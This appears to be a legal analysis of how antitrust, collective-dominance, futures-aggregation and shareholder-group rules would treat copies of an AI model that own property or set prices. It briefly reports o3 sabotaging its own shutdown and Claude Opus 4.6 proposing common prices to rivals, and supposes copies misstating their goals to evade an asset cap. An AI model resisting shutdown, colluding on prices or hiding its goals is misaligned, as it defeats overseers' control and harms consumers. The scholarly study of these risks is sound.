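The answer is different when a company runs copies on behalf of others. An AI developer might host copies for a dozen competing hotels on the same servers, with each copy acting and earning profits for only one hotel. Sharing a host would not make the hotels a single actor, just as working through a single company did not make the competing mattress makers in *Sealy* a single actor.

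### Copies deployed by rival companies

Suppose two competing retailers each deploy a copy of the same model. Each retailer keeps its own profits and can change its copy's instructions or switch to another model. The retailers are separate economic actors under *American Needle*, so Section 1 and Article 101 can apply to them. An authority still has to prove an agreement or a concerted practice.

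*Decoding Algorithmic Price Fixing*, in Today's General Counsel, regards the competitors' conduct as lawful if they independently choose the same model, trained on public data, and treat its output as one consideration in setting their own prices. It cites *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a different case from the one in Seattle. If the competitors agree to adopt whatever price the model chooses, the article regards their conduct as probably illegal.

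Many AI agents would fall between these versions. Each retailer might let its copy set prices without review, but promise its rival nothing. Glad said that companies should expect questions if their pricing system needs competitors' confidential data to function. A copy that sees only public prices and its own deployer's data does not need that confidential data. In *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, Hovenkamp makes liability depend on what the human participants agreed to do, and these retailers have agreed to nothing. Two copies could therefore charge the same high price without either retailer breaking US law, although this is an inference from cases about simpler software.

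How a developer sells the model could change the result. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for harm involving AI systems, recounts allegations that RealPage required landlords to justify overrides and referred disagreements to "pricing advisors". A developer that imposed similar conditions on competing retailers might be the hub of a conspiracy if each retailer knew that the others had accepted them. The government also brought a Section 2 claim against RealPage, alleging that it dominated the market for software like its own. A dominant AI developer could face a similar claim even if its customers were treated as separate enterprises.

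### Shared weights as agreement or contact

Common training is not an agreement under US law, because it usually takes place before any deployer has chosen the model and commits nobody to anything. Two copies that raise prices because they learned the same lessons are much like two managers who studied the same textbook. Under *Theatre Enterprises* and *Twombly*, their parallel conduct alone would not be enough to show an agreement.

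A plaintiff might rely instead on *Interstate Circuit*, where the film distributors did not need to talk to each other because each knew that the others had received the same letter. A copy that recognises a rival as another copy may also know how the rival will reason. But the letter proposed joint action, and ordinary training does not include such a proposal. Predicting a rival's behaviour from shared weights is closer to conscious parallelism than to agreement, even if the prediction is unusually accurate.

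The argument is stronger if the copies also share a memory. Suppose one copy works out a plan to raise prices, and someone then duplicates its whole conversation forty times. The original copy made the plan alone, so there was no agreement at that point. But each of the forty copies now remembers the plan and can infer that the others do too. If each is free to abandon the plan and none does, they resemble distributors who take part in a scheme knowing that it requires joint action. If the copies were legal persons, a court could plausibly find an agreement, though it would be the first to do so.

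Sethi would make agreements easier to establish because he denies that they require shared intent, collective decision-making or non-public information. In his view, tacit collusion by algorithm counts as a tacit agreement if it depends on a mechanism that is demonstrably inefficient and that a court could practicably remedy. Shared weights would probably not meet even this test. A good model has obvious benefits, and forcing rivals to use different models might not reduce prices much, since Lee found a significant reduction only in the market where all four sellers used different ones. A program's punishment of price cuts would fit Sethi's test better.

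Shared weights are also unlikely to count as contact in EU law. Choosing a popular model reveals little about a company's plans, because a copy's behaviour also depends on its instructions. If a deployer also published its full pricing instructions, any rival could run a copy with them and work out roughly what the deployer would charge next month. An authority might compare publishing them to announcing future prices, and the deployer would then need to show, like the producers in *Wood Pulp II*, that customers had some use for the information.

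### Anna, Betty and the algorithmic corporation

Copies that owned property might have economic interests of their own, and it would matter whether those interests were really separate. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues consider a related problem in liability for harm, not antitrust. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's act to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into units with stable and coherent goals. They argue that the law needs thick identity to penalise AI systems in a way that changes their behaviour.

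Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. But suppose the twins are equally happy whichever of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's wrongs so that Betty remains free to pursue their aims, and may give Betty her property before a court can seize it. They conclude that the law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, where it has to punish both.

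The second pair of twins would also defeat an asset cap, since limiting Anna's wealth achieves nothing if Betty can spend hers on the same things. They would also have no reason to compete with each other, so grouping them by goal gives the same result as asking whether they have a complete unity of interest, as in *Copperweld*. But grouping by goal leaves out the other part of *Copperweld*'s reasoning, the parent's power to control its subsidiary.

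There is little evidence about which pair of twins real copies resemble. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them the machine held their only copy and they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. But the message also made the shutdown sound permanent, which might explain the result just as well.

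Since nobody can read an AI's goals directly, one proposal is to let AI systems sort themselves through an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and sue. An AI manager would receive a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to other systems. For example, it could allow one copy to inspect network settings and another to spend up to $100. Every act that carried the A-corp's digital certificate would bind the company, even if a subordinate system had misused its permission.

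An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the manager would have good reason to share broad powers only with systems that had the same goal. Others might spend the company's money on something else. A copy could trust its exact copies only if its goal was shared rather than self-regarding. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money, and the surviving companies would tend to have coherent goals.

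Argentina's government sent Congress a bill proposing something similar on 29 May 2026. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by the same three scholars, explains that the bill would create "Automated Companies" run by AI agents and make their assets available to pay for harm the agents cause. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personality would hand AI a master key to economic and political systems. The scholars reply that registration and disclosure would keep such companies under control, and they criticise the bill for omitting a registry, digital keys and disclosure of the human owners.

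Even a well-designed registry would not solve the problem of the asset cap. The incentives in an A-corp encourage each company to have one goal, but they don't encourage copies that share a goal to stay in a single company. Arbel and colleagues foresee that AI systems might register a company for every copy, but expect the expense and inconvenience to discourage them, just as AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. That is reasonable when a company gains little by splitting. Under a $10 million cap, however, splitting into forty companies could protect another $350 million, enough to cover substantial registration expenses.

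### Who could be the parent

In the decisions that treated several companies as one, someone owned the companies or directed their business. A court considering AI copies that own property could likewise look for someone who owns the copies or directs their business.

The developer trained the model and so influenced what all its copies tend to do. It can also switch off copies that run on its servers, but not copies that others run from published weights. If the copies keep what they earn, the developer has no right to their profits, whereas Copperweld was entitled to all of Regal's. EU law requires actual influence over conduct on the market, and general training seems too remote from particular purchases or prices. Treating the developer as the parent would also make every copy of the model in the world part of one entity, and could make the developer pay for any copy's infringement. A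 court would be unlikely to go that far unless the developer directed the copies' business.

The precedents apply most easily to A-corps with human owners. If one person owned forty A-corps outright, the reasoning in *Century Oil Tool* and *Hydrotherm* would make them a single enterprise. If forty unrelated people owned one each, the companies would be separate, even if the AI systems running them shared a goal. A court would thus group the companies by their owners, while Arbel and colleagues would want it to consider the AI systems' goals. Partial ownership would make the outcome less certain. *Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability*, a law review comment, finds the same uncertainty in cases about ordinary subsidiaries.

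The human owner of an A-corp could count as its parent even though AI systems make the decisions, because Copperweld only needed to have control over Regal, not to use it. Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner could take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and wind the company up. An AI with its own property rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would need protection from that power. The more fully an AI owned its property, the weaker the case would be for treating a human as its parent.

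A coordinating copy might control access to all forty companies, instruct the other copies and cancel their permissions if they disobeyed. The closest US precedent is the dispute over Premier Health Partners, in which judges disagreed about whether control by contract had made several hospitals one actor. *Forms of Joint Conduct and Collaboration* likewise treats control without share ownership as an open question. An EU authority would have an easier case, because it can rely on economic and organisational links to show decisive influence. In either system, the coordinator would look like a cartel manager if the copies had self-regarding goals, and more like a parent company if they had a shared goal.

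This choice would exclude copies that had nothing to do with the coordinator, and the digital permissions would help show who was in charge. But it would be easy to evade. Copies with a shared goal need little direction, so the coordinator could set up forty companies, give each copy its own key and then give up its powers.

If nobody controls the copies, their shared goal is the only remaining basis for treating them as a single entity. They seem to have the unity of interest described in *Copperweld*, rather than the common purpose of a cartel, because their goal does not depend on which copy receives the money. A defendant could argue under *American Needle* that the copies have no separate economic interests to join.

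However, the team of horses in *Copperweld* had a single driver, and these copies have none. New instructions or experiences might change one copy's goal, and nobody would have the power to correct it. Two charities trying to cure the same disease may not mind which succeeds, but few people would call them a single enterprise. A court that closely followed existing decisions would probably treat copies without a parent as separate entities. Treating them as one entity solely because they share a goal would be new law, though the Court's reasoning about interests gives it some support.

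### How a shared goal affects proof of agreement

An authority that could not show that the copies were one enterprise might find it just as hard to show that they had conspired. In the earlier example of two sellers, copies with a shared goal would earn 100 in total if both charged the high price, 95 if one undercut the other, and 40 if both charged the low price. Charging the high price would therefore increase the total whatever the other copy charged, so a copy would not need a promise from the other or even a good prediction of its price. Restraint would no longer be against a copy's own interest, and that plus factor would lose its force.

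In a single month, copies would hold back without fearing retaliation only if their interests coincided almost completely. Suppose a copy gives the other's profit half as much weight as its own. Joint restraint earns each copy 50, which it values at 50 + 25 = 75. Undercutting earns it 90 and leaves the other with 5, which it values at 90 + 2.5 = 92.5, so it undercuts. It would hold back only if it gave the other's profit at least eight ninths of the weight of its own. Restraint by copies that put some extra weight on their own profit could therefore still be evidence of an agreement, although, as with other sellers, they may hold back because they expect retaliation in later months.

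Messages between copies would be better evidence. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts that in the Vending-Bench simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". A similar note from a human sales manager would be damaging in a price-fixing case. The paper warns that it may be impossible to ascribe intent in the traditional sense to an AI agent. A court could partly avoid this problem if the law attributed the agent's acts to a company, as it does the acts of human managers.

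A-corps would be such companies, but under the proposal, an act without the company's digital certificate would not count as the company's act. Copies could then discuss prices in uncertified messages and use the certificate only for the resulting sales. To apply Section 1 to A-corps, the law would have to attribute the uncertified messages to them too.

### Different goals, hidden goals and innocent deployers

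Copies with the same weights may have different goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The two might cooperate if either flight would do, or they might fight over the money. Keppo and colleagues found that giving two otherwise identical copies different instructions about future profit more than halved their price increase. These differences are a decisive objection to treating all copies of a model as one entity, but not to a rule based on shared goals. That rule would also apply to systems from different developers when they share a goal.

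A rule based on goals is harder to apply because nobody can observe goals. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. The copies' explanations may not help, since *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that an agent's written reasoning is not reliable evidence of collusion. Copies might also misrepresent their goals in order to appear independent under an asset cap or united when accused of conspiracy.

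A court might learn more from how copies use their money. A copy pursuing only its own interests would rarely pay another's debts, give away a profitable contract or transfer funds without expecting repayment. Regular transfers of this kind would be good evidence of a shared goal, unless a deployer had ordered them. Their absence would prove little, because copies that each had enough money could pursue a shared goal for years without making any.

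Treating copies as a single entity could also harm innocent deployers. Suppose a florist uses a copy of a model, and other copies of it fix the price of cement. The existing rules on related companies would probably not make the florist liable. *Lenox MacLaren* requires each company to have taken part in the scheme, and *Sumal* requires close ties between the companies and a connection between the defendant's business and the infringement.

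An asset cap offers no comparable protection, because it applies whether or not anyone has done wrong. If the florist's copy held $50,000 in its own name and a court counted its holdings with those of copies that had already reached the limit, the florist's copy would exceed the cap because of what strangers owned. This is a good reason to require a link such as common control, a common owner or transfers of money between the copies, beyond shared weights or a similar goal.

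### The effect of unity on market power

Suppose forty copies sell in the same market and each has 2% of it. None has market power alone, but together they have 80% of the market. US courts have no fixed threshold for monopoly power, though Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alcoa* (1945) that 90% was enough, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly too little. A court that treated the copies as one enterprise would probably find that they had monopoly power at 80%. If each had only 0.5%, they would have 20% together, well below the level at which Section 2 normally applies.

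| How a court treats the forty copies | 2% each, 80% together | 0.5% each, 20% together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, with no agreement | Probably neither section applies | Probably neither section applies |
| Separate, with an agreement on prices | Section 1 applies | Section 1 applies |
| One enterprise | Section 2 may apply | Probably neither section applies |

A finding that the copies are a single entity would rule out conspiracy among them. But if they held 80% of the market, they could face a monopolization claim, and a court could consider their conduct together, as the Tenth Circuit accepted in principle in *Lenox MacLaren*. The authority would still have to prove exclusionary conduct, because US law allows a monopolist to charge high prices. The risk would be greater in the EU, where Article 102 also prohibits a dominant undertaking from imposing unfair prices.

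If the copies together held 20% of the market, being a single entity would be a strong defence against a price-fixing charge. Price fixing is illegal per se even when the conspirators have a small market share, but a single enterprise with the same share may set one price for everything it sells. An authority that proved the copies were a single entity would therefore defeat its own case under Section 1.

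The *Copperweld* majority tolerated this gap partly because the government can challenge one company's acquisition of another. That safeguard would be weaker for copies, because a copy that starts thirty-nine more doesn't acquire a competitor. There may be no transaction to challenge until the copies begin to buy other businesses.

### The $360 million example

In the original example, forty copies with $9 million each bought the same scarce computing capacity in one week without exchanging messages. If the copies were property, the actors would be their deployers. If they owned the money themselves, the result would depend on why they all bought:

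- If they read the same news and separately reached the same conclusion, they did not agree. This follows from the decisions on parallel conduct by companies.
- If each bought because it predicted that the others would, their conduct was conscious parallelism, which is lawful in the US. Without contact among them, it would not be a concerted practice in the EU either.
- If a single deployer told them all to buy, they might be one enterprise, provided that the deployer controlled them and was entitled to their gains. If the copies kept their own gains and each knew that the others had the same instruction, the deployer might instead be the hub of a conspiracy.
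- If they all came from one conversation that contained the plan, a court might find an agreement among copies with self-regarding goals. With a shared goal, they would have a better argument that they were one enterprise, but no precedent for it without a parent.

In most of these versions, the purchase would probably be lawful. Even a single enterprise would be unlikely to violate Section 2, because $360 million would probably not give it enough power as a buyer except in a very narrow market.

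None of these results would determine whether the copies had exceeded the $10 million cap. In *Copperweld*, the U.S. Supreme Court wanted to keep courts from reviewing ordinary business decisions within a firm for their effect on competition, a concern unrelated to how much wealth one AI should have. Copies might be separate enough to conspire under antitrust law but still count as "one AI" under the cap, or the reverse.

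The two questions also differ in scope. In *American Needle*, the football teams were separate actors when licensing their logos, though they might have counted as one for another decision. A ruling that forty copies acted as one when they bought computing capacity would similarly apply only to that purchase. The cap, however, would apply at all times to everything the copies owned, including property acquired before their instructions or memories diverged.

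The Lenox decision does not require a court to give "enterprise" in an antitrust case the same meaning as "one AI" in a different statute. A regulator might cite it to argue that the law should be consistent, since Lenox could not treat the Medtronic companies as one enterprise for one purpose and as separate for another. But Lenox was trying to do both in the same lawsuit, on the same theory.

The court would have to interpret the cap according to its purpose. If the legislature wanted to limit the wealth available for any one goal, the twins would be a better guide than *Copperweld*, and forty copies with a shared goal should have a single allowance. If the legislature wanted to stop people from accumulating wealth through AI systems they own, the court should count by human owner, and the copies' goals would matter much less.

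## Legal rules that need no agreement

Section 5 of the FTC Act and the EU law on collective dominance can apply to competitors that have made no agreement with each other. The US rules on commodity trading and large shareholdings are closer to an asset cap, because they add together what several accounts or investors hold.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 prohibits "unfair methods of competition". In 1914 Congress deliberately left the phrase undefined so that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against practices the Sherman Act did not cover. The FTC therefore does not always have to prove an agreement, whereas a plaintiff under Section 1 of the Sherman Act must. However, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs cannot sue for unfair methods of competition. The FTC can order a company to stop the practice but cannot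 obtain triple damages.

The main obstacle to using Section 5 against tacit collusion is the Second Circuit's decision in *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.* (1984), which lawyers call *Ethyl*. Four companies made lead compounds that refiners added to gasoline to prevent engine knock. Du Pont and Ethyl together had about 72% of sales. The compounds were alike, demand was shrinking, and refiners bought about the same amount at any likely price.

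The FTC objected to three practices. Du Pont and Ethyl quoted only prices that included delivery, which made their offers easy to compare. They gave customers a few days' more notice of price increases than their contracts required. They also promised each customer that no other customer would pay less, so neither company could undercut its competitors for one customer without cutting its price for all. The FTC conceded that the companies had not agreed to do any of this, but argued that the practices reduced competition by making each producer more certain of the others' prices.

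The Second Circuit set aside the FTC's order. Judge Mansfield wrote that, without a tacit agreement, the FTC must show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. Ethyl had begun all three practices when it was the only producer, so it had no competitors to coordinate with. Its promise of equal prices also reassured small refiners that large oil companies were not getting a discount.

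The judges also doubted that the practices had done any harm, since Nalco, one of the smaller producers, sold more than 80% of its output below its list price. Judge Lumbard would have decided the case on this ground alone. He thought a somewhat vague standard might be tolerable under Section 5 because a company that violates the section faces only an order about its future conduct.

*Ethyl* was the last of three appeals between 1980 and 1984 in which courts rejected the FTC's attempts to go beyond the other antitrust laws. The FTC has since brought few cases of this kind, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The main exception is the invitation to collude, an offer to fix prices that a competitor does not accept. Section 1 does not apply to such an offer because there is no agreement.

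In November 2022, the FTC adopted a much broader view in a policy statement. The statement's criteria are whether conduct is coercive, exploitative, collusive or otherwise unfair in a similar way, and whether it tends to harm competitive conditions. According to JD Supra's *FTC Policy Statement on the Scope of Unfair Methods of Competition*, the examples of unlawful conduct include practices that facilitate tacit coordination. The FTC's theory in *Ethyl* would fit that description well, but a policy statement cannot overrule a court.

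The statement's political support is also uncertain. It "remains formally on the books", according to Mondaq's *Old Debates Die Hard*, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has neither endorsed nor rejected it. In September 2026 another commissioner, Mark Meador, called for more cases that rely on Section 5 alone. Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026) describes a bill before Congress that would instead abolish the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition.

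The FTC's case against Amazon over Project Nessie may show how far Section 5 reaches, since the agency does not claim that Amazon agreed on prices with its rivals. In 2024 a federal judge in Seattle let the claim proceed without deciding whether the program was unlawful.

Suppose forty rival retailers each let a copy of the same AI model set prices, and prices rise. Under *Ethyl*, each retailer could answer that it chose the model because it works well. The FTC would have a stronger case against a retailer whose internal messages showed that it chose the model because its rivals' copies would recognise and match its price increases.

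The FTC would have an even weaker case over the forty copies that bought computing capacity in the same week. They had an obvious business reason to buy, and nothing in the example suggests an anticompetitive purpose. If one copy had proposed to the others that they all hold down the price they paid, the FTC could treat the message as an invitation to collude even if none of them replied. The FTC would have to bring that case against the deployer unless the law made the copy a legal person.

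### Collective dominance in EU law

Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position by "one or more undertakings", so several independent companies can hold such a position together. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), the European Court of Justice held that companies are collectively dominant if, from an economic point of view, they act on the market as a collective entity. An agreement between them can show this, but the Court said none is required and the structure of the market may be enough.

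The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, set out when market structure is enough in *Airtours* (2002). The Commission had blocked a merger between two British package-holiday companies, which would have left three large ones with about 80% of the market. It feared that the three would tacitly restrict the number of holidays they offered. The court annulled the decision because the Commission had not proved three conditions:

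- Each company must be able to find out, quickly and accurately enough, whether the others are following the common policy.
- The companies must have a lasting incentive not to depart from that policy, which normally means that the others could retaliate.
- Competitors outside the group and customers must be unable to undo the results, for example by expanding or by buying elsewhere.

These are roughly the conditions under which tacit collusion can last in a repeated game. *Airtours* was about predicting the effects of a merger, but the court applied the same conditions to Article 102 in *Piau* (2005). In *Impala* (2008), the Court of Justice warned against checking them off mechanically and told authorities to explain how the coordination would work as a whole.

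The second condition, a threat of retaliation, does not suit copies of an AI model well. Copies with a shared goal can coordinate without such a threat, so a court that required one would miss the most stable kind of coordination. For copies with self-regarding goals, an authority would need evidence that they punish undercutting, and in Lee's simulated markets such copies often did not punish it.

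Even if the companies are collectively dominant, the authority has to prove an abuse, because Article 102 does not prohibit dominance itself. The shipping companies in *Compagnie Maritime Belge* broke the law by scheduling cut-price sailings to drive out their only competitor. Tacitly collusive prices are not automatically an abuse. An authority could challenge them as unfair, but it would have to show that they were excessive relative to the product's value, and courts find this hard to measure. If high prices were enough to prove an abuse, a judge would face Turner's problem of telling each company what it should charge instead.

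The case against the forty copies would probably fail at the first step, proving dominance, because they would have market power only in a very narrow market. A single week's purchases are also weak evidence of a lasting common policy. An authority that did prove dominance would still need evidence of abuse, for example that the copies bought capacity they had no use for in order to keep it from rivals.

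### Position limits in commodity trading

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many futures contracts one person may hold in certain commodities, such as wheat and crude oil, because a trader who holds too many may be able to distort the market price. A futures contract is a commitment to buy or sell a commodity at a fixed price on a later date. Like an asset cap, a position limit is easy to evade by splitting holdings among several accounts, so the CFTC has an aggregation rule, section 150.4 of *Limits on Positions* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations.

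Under the CFTC's basic rule, all the positions in any account that a person controls, or in which the person owns at least 10%, count as that person's own. People who trade under an express or implied agreement are also treated as one person. But control or ownership is enough without any agreement, and the CFTC can usually prove either from documents such as powers of attorney and ownership records.

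Another provision, which the CFTC adopted in 2016, covers accounts or funds with "substantially identical trading strategies". According to the law firm Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Position Aggregation Rules* (2016), it applies no matter how small the trader's stake is, but counts only the trader's proportionate share of each fund's positions.

For example, suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts and an investor owns 9% of each of forty funds. Each fund holds 900 contracts and follows the same strategy. No stake reaches 10%, so without this provision the investor would not have to add the funds' positions together. But the investor's share is 81 contracts in each fund and 3,240 altogether, more than three times the limit.

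The provision applies only when one person holds or controls positions in more than one of the accounts. Copies of one AI model could well trade identically, but that alone would not bring them under it. A guide by the law firm Sidley gives the hypothetical example of two people who together launch two potato funds with identical strategies. If two strangers each ran one of the funds, the identical strategies would not matter.

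Even with this restriction, the industry found the provision too broad. Investors had objected that they might have to add up positions they did not know their funds held. Since 2017, CFTC staff have issued no-action letters promising not to recommend enforcement if traders meet certain conditions. According to the National Law Review, the 2019 letter confined the provision to people who hold positions in several accounts to evade the limits. In June 2025, the trade associations FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG (2025) sought a further extension of the relief, due to expire that August. Under this relief, identical trading and common control do not trigger the provision unless the trader also intends to evade the limits.

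Section 150.4 also exempts some owners from the basic rule if the companies they own trade independently. A parent that owns 10% or more of another company need not add up their positions if, among other things:

- neither knows the other's trading decisions, and written procedures keep the information apart;
- they do not share employees who control trading;
- they use separately developed and independent trading systems.

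Certain funds and other institutions can also qualify for an exemption by leaving their trading to an independent account controller, a registered professional who makes the decisions without their day-to-day direction. Neither exemption applies to the provision on identical strategies.

Companies that use the same AI model could have difficulty meeting the requirement of separately developed systems. Two subsidiaries might hide every trade from each other and still rely on copies with identical weights. They could argue that the model is a general tool, like a spreadsheet, and that each developed its own trading system by writing its own instructions. That argument would be weak if the instructions were short and the model devised the strategy.

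### Shareholder groups under Section 13(d)

Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the holding. Other shareholders then know that control of the company may be about to change. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) shortened the disclosure deadline from ten days to five business days.

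The statute treats people who act as a group to acquire, hold or sell a company's shares as one person and adds their holdings together, so that two investors acting together can't avoid disclosure by buying 4% each. It does not define a group, and lawyers have long argued about whether the members must have an agreement.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments Beneficial Ownership Reporting* explains that the SEC proposed amending its rules in 2022 to settle the question but did not adopt the change. Instead, the SEC issued guidance on the existing law. The answer depends on all the circumstances and "not solely on the presence or absence of an express agreement", according to the passage quoted in Thompson Coburn's *Final rules issued amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G beneficial ownership reporting* (2023). There must at least be signs of an informal arrangement or of coordination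 for a common purpose.

This standard partly resembles antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act also covers unspoken agreements, and neither law treats similar behaviour alone as proof. In *Hallwood Realty v. Gotham Partners* (2002), the Second Circuit upheld a finding that several investors were not a group, although they had talked to each other and bought units in the same partnership.

Under its guidance, the SEC may regard investors as a group even if none of them promised anything, in one situation: an investor who is about to disclose a large holding tells others beforehand so that they will buy too, and they buy as a result. An AI copy that told other copies about its coming purchase could create the same risk for its deployer.

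Some investors have lighter duties under Section 13(d). A person who acquires no more than 2% of the shares within twelve months is exempt, though a related provision may still require a report. An investor with less than 20% and no intention of influencing control can file a shorter form. These exceptions matter less than they would under a cap on ownership, because a group that crosses 5% has to disclose its holdings but does not have to sell any shares.

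### Forty copies as traders and shareholders

The forty copies in the original example bought computing capacity itself, so neither the futures rule nor the shareholding rule applies to them. Two similar examples can test these rules. In the first, each copy trades for an account with 900 futures contracts, when the limit is 1,000. In the second, each copy buys 0.2% of a chip maker's shares, or 8% in all. If the copies own these assets themselves, the examples assume that the law treats them as persons.

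| Why all forty bought | Futures: 36,000 contracts in total | Shares: 8% in total |
|---|---|---|
| They read the same news and decided separately | Separate, unless one person controls the accounts or has a large enough stake in them | No group |
| Each predicted that the others would buy | Separate, with the same exception | Probably no group |
| One deployer told them all to buy | One position, if the deployer controls the trading | One holding, if the deployer can vote or sell the shares |
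| They all came from one conversation that contained the plan | Possibly one position, because of an implied understanding | Possibly a group, because of the common plan |

The copies have the same weights in every row, but this never determines the result. A shared goal would not be enough either. It might meet Section 13(d)'s requirement of a common purpose, but the SEC would still have to find coordination. Under the futures rule, the CFTC would have to find either an understanding among the copies or a person who controlled or owned the accounts.

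If one deployer directs all forty accounts, the CFTC's task is much easier because it does not have to determine the copies' goals or whether they communicated. But a deployer who gave up all control over the copies and any share of their gains would probably fall outside the basic rule.

### Why a court cannot simply borrow these rules

A court combines futures accounts because a CFTC rule, issued under powers from Congress, requires it. That rule, Section 150.4, applies only "for the purpose of applying the position limits", and the group provision in Section 13(d) likewise applies only to its own subsection. A judge interpreting an asset cap could cite both provisions as examples of how lawmakers prevent evasion, but could not enforce them against an AI that had only bought land or computing capacity.

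The details of an aggregation rule are also policy choices. The CFTC could have set its ownership threshold at 5% or 20% instead of 10%, and the ordinary meaning of "own" would not tell a court which to use for AI copies. If the cap had no aggregation rule, the copies' lawyers would argue that legislators know how to write one and chose not to. The regulator could reply that a cap would be pointless if any AI could avoid it by copying itself. This is a good argument for combining copies made to evade the limit, but it does not justify adopting another statute's entire test.

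The SEC can define a group loosely because a mistaken finding usually means some paperwork and publicity for investors. Under an asset cap, an innocent owner might lose property through the same mistake, so a court would have reason to require clearer authority and stronger evidence.

A legislature could avoid much of the difficulty by writing an aggregation rule into the cap or authorising an agency to make one. The agency could choose a threshold and exemptions suited to AI systems. Its rule would have to stay within the agency's statutory powers, and since *Loper Bright* (2024), US federal courts decide whether it does without deferring to the agency's reading of the statute.
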